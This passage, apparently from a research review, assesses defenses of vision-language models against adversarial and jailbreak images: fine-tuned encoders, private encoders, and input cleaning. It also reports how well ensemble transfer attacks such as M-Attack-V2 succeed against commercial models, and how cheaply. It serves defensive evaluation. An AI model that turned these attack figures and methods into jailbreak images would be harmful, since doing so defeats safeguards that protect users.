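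**A modified encoder** gives protection that depends on the kind of training. Ordinary fine-tuning stopped standard jailbreak images made on Qwen2-VL, but images designed to survive fine-tuning still worked on most requests. The evidence for adversarial fine-tuning is stronger. Huang and colleagues' universal perturbations lowered the classification scores of ordinary encoders by around 70%, but lowered FARE's by only 13.4% and TeCoA's by 6.6%. Both encoders had been trained only on perturbations that limit the change to each pixel. When the researchers limited the total size of the perturbation instead, the losses rose to 58.3% and 27.0%. A visible patch lowered both scores by about 96%. Adversarial fine-tuning also lowers quality on clean images, and publishing the fine-tuned encoder can help attackers, as FARE did against MiniGPT-4.

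**A private encoder** keeps attackers from using an exact copy, which probably stops many simple attacks. Against the commercial models of 2026, targeted attacks from a single CLIP encoder succeeded no more than 5% of the time. But secrecy didn't stop the stronger ensemble attacks, which need little compute. A light version of M-Attack-V2 takes about 24 seconds per image on one consumer graphics card. Similarly, an attacker able to pick the best image from many dissimilar surrogates would have succeeded against the deepfake detectors about 64% of the time.

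No study has put a private and a public encoder into otherwise identical VLMs, so the benefit of secrecy has not been measured. A private encoder trained from scratch with a standard recipe may well share weaknesses with public encoders. Adding adversarial images to its training seems a better defense than secrecy, but the results for patches show that the training must cover more than one kind of attack.

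Processing the input can add some protection whichever encoder the developer chooses. JPEG compression takes little compute but did little against M-Attack-V2, which still succeeded 97% of the time on GPT-4o. Diffusion cleaning worked far better at its stronger setting, but that setting comes close to redrawing the image and could remove details users need.

Developers should test their models with several surrogates that differ in family and patch size. Testing Claude Sonnet 5.5 with only AttackVLM and one CLIP encoder would have shown a 1–2% attack success rate, while a stronger attack with four encoders succeeded 97% of the time.
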